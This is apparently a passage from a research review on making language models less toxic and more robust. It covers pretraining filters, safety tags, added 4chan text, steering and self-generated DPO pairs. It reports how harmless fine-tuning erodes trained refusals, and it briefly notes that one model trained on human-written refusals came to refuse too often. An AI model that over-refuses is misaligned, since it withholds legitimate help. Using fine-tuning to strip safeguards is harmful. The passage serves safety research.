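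Developers who use labels must also choose a definition of toxicity before pretraining begins. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tried to avoid this by replacing the two labels with 844 features of meaning, which users can combine to steer the model towards or away from a described behaviour. Their three-billion-parameter model resisted hostile inputs better than comparable models steered with prompts or by shifting activations. They did not test whether users can still steer the model this way after fine-tuning.

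### Whether an earlier start makes the change last

The strongest evidence that pretraining can make restraint more durable concerns harmful requests, not toxic language. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web text. They gave every model the same kind of supervised safety training, after which all of them refused nearly all harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tested them again:

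| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With unsafe text rewritten to explain its dangers | 33.6% |
| With example refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and a safer way of generating text | 8.4% |

Deleting unsafe text made the model less robust than leaving it in, perhaps because the model had never seen what it was supposed to refuse. In the last step, the researchers inserted a tag throughout unsafe passages and added a search procedure that runs when the model generates text. The search considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to that tag, which takes extra computation for every reply.

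Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during instruction tuning, and that model fulfilled about 30% of harmful requests. They attribute the gap between this result and the other model's 8% to when the tags were added. But the 30% model had ordinary pretraining, while the 8% model apparently also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

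The best time to start also depended on how the model generated text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, with only safe text before that. With ordinary generation, models that started at 20% were the most robust after fine-tuning on mathematics, although they had seen less of the safety data than those that started at 0%. With the tag-based search, starting at 0% worked best.

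*Deep Ignorance* (2025) seems to contradict the finding that deleting unsafe text doesn't help. Its models were pretrained without text related to biological threats. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on about 300 million tokens, intended to restore knowledge of those threats. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore it either. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that undoing strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

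The results are compatible, because unrelated fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse but can't supply facts the model has never seen. Avoiding toxicity probably depends more on that kind of tendency than on missing knowledge, since insulting someone takes common words and perhaps a stereotype, not the specialist knowledge needed to design a pathogen.

Models can also work out unwanted behaviour from harmless data. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A small model was allowed to explain what a drug does, including its dangers, but not to name a drug that would cause a given harm. The researchers deleted every training example that went from a harm to a drug. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of the forbidden requests, because it could reverse statements such as "drug B leads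 to heart failure". Deleting all mention of harmful effects cut this to nearly zero, but also lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Even if a toxicity filter deletes every remark about a Black colleague being "so articulate" from the pretraining data, the model can still produce one by combining an ordinary compliment with a stereotype. Deleting the stereotype too would remove knowledge that the model needs to recognise the insult.

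Li and colleagues instead added a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words. In the artificial world, the model answered 2.2% of forbidden requests after fine-tuning and was 75.0% accurate on permitted ones. The method also made a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on real web text more resistant to fine-tuning. Both models write verdicts as they answer and stop after "unsafe", which works as a kind of output filter. The later instruction data also contained verdicts, so the results can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

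Experiments with larger models are still rare. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added documents about AI systems that behave well to the training data. This reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and a weaker effect persisted through later training. The result shows that pretraining data can influence a finished assistant, but again the study didn't measure toxicity.

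None of these studies answers the question for toxicity rewards. A direct test would pretrain the same model separately on ordinary, filtered and labelled text, give each version the same reward training, fine-tune them all on harmless instructions, and compare how toxic their text becomes.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should sometimes include more toxic text. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as

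E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some useful feature, moving the model's activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts that feature by 0.8. In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled when the training data contained more examples of it.

To test the idea on language, they pretrained models with about a billion parameters on C4, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the share of 4chan from 0% to 25%. Probes of the attention heads detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately in the 25% model than in the model without 4chan, and more heads had highly accurate probes.

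The practical benefit was much larger. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. Steering shifts the outputs of 30 attention heads as the model generates text.

| Pretraining text | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
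| C4 | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model before treatment but much less toxic after DPO, at almost the same loss. DPO may have done so little for the C4 model because the preference data were general rather than chosen for toxicity. The 4chan data hardly improved the results of fine-tuning on written examples. In a fair comparison of steering, between settings with a similar loss, the 4chan model had a clear advantage on ToxiGen but none on RealToxicityPrompts.

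C4 isn't as clean as Li and colleagues suggest, so the study doesn't show that strict filtering is a mistake. DeepMind's model trained on unfiltered C4 often produced toxic text even from harmless prompts. Ordinary web text may already contain enough abuse for a larger model to represent toxicity well, in which case developers would only need to avoid deleting too much of it.

Adding toxic text also relies on later training to keep suppressing toxic output. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the treated models for another purpose, after which other small models have often lost their restraint. If fine-tuning undid the DPO training, the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts would rise back towards 46.1, and the C4 model's only towards 31.2. This risk matters most for models that anyone can download. Rewriting toxic text, as Maini and colleagues did, also teaches a model about abuse but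 gives it fewer examples to imitate.

### Letting the model judge itself

A finished model can also supply its own training pairs, which avoids both a new pretraining run and human labels. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, did this with four instruction-tuned models:

1. The model writes freely, then flags toxic expressions in its own text. The 50 most frequent become a list of warning signs.
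2. The model continues ToxiGen prompts. When an expression from the list appears, the model judges the sentence and rewrites it if it is toxic.
3. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewritten sentence to the original.

On new ToxiGen prompts, the share of toxic outputs fell from 34–40% to 8–22%. Training on an existing set of human-written pairs left the share at 16–34%. Perspective graded the outputs but had no part in building the pairs, so the drop was not merely the result of the models learning to meet their own criteria.

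A model may also learn more easily from text it wrote itself. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice between human-written refusals and the model's own. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on its own refusals avoided both problems.

But a model's own judgments of toxicity are also an imperfect proxy. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to classify ToxiGen statements, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B missed no toxic ones and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. The pretrained-only version flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Much of the instruction-tuned model's accuracy therefore came from Meta's later training, which itself relied on human judgments. Llama 2 7B Chat had also had such training, but it still flagged 46% of the harmless statements.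 If it had built its own training pairs, it could have learned to avoid many harmless statements about minorities.

The word list also leaves a gap, because a sentence that contains none of the 50 expressions never reaches the judge. The list can include phrases that are offensive only in context, but like any word filter, it will miss most contempt that is politely worded. And if the model fails to flag an offensive joke, it creates no pair, so nothing in the procedure corrects the mistake.

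Another limit is that toxic text written by language models is less varied than text written by people. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compares the two as training data for tools that rewrite insults. The human text contained 390 different insults, more than any of the models' text, and produced the best tool. Qwen3 32B used one obscenity more than 15,000 times. A model trained on its own toxic sentences at least learns to avoid the insults it tends to write, but it may respond poorly to insults that users write.

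*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* uses probes of the model's activations to choose the preferred response in each DPO pair. The paper doesn't predict that this will reduce toxicity more than an ordinary classifier would, because toxicity is easy to detect in the text itself. But contempt is much harder to detect in text than swearing is.
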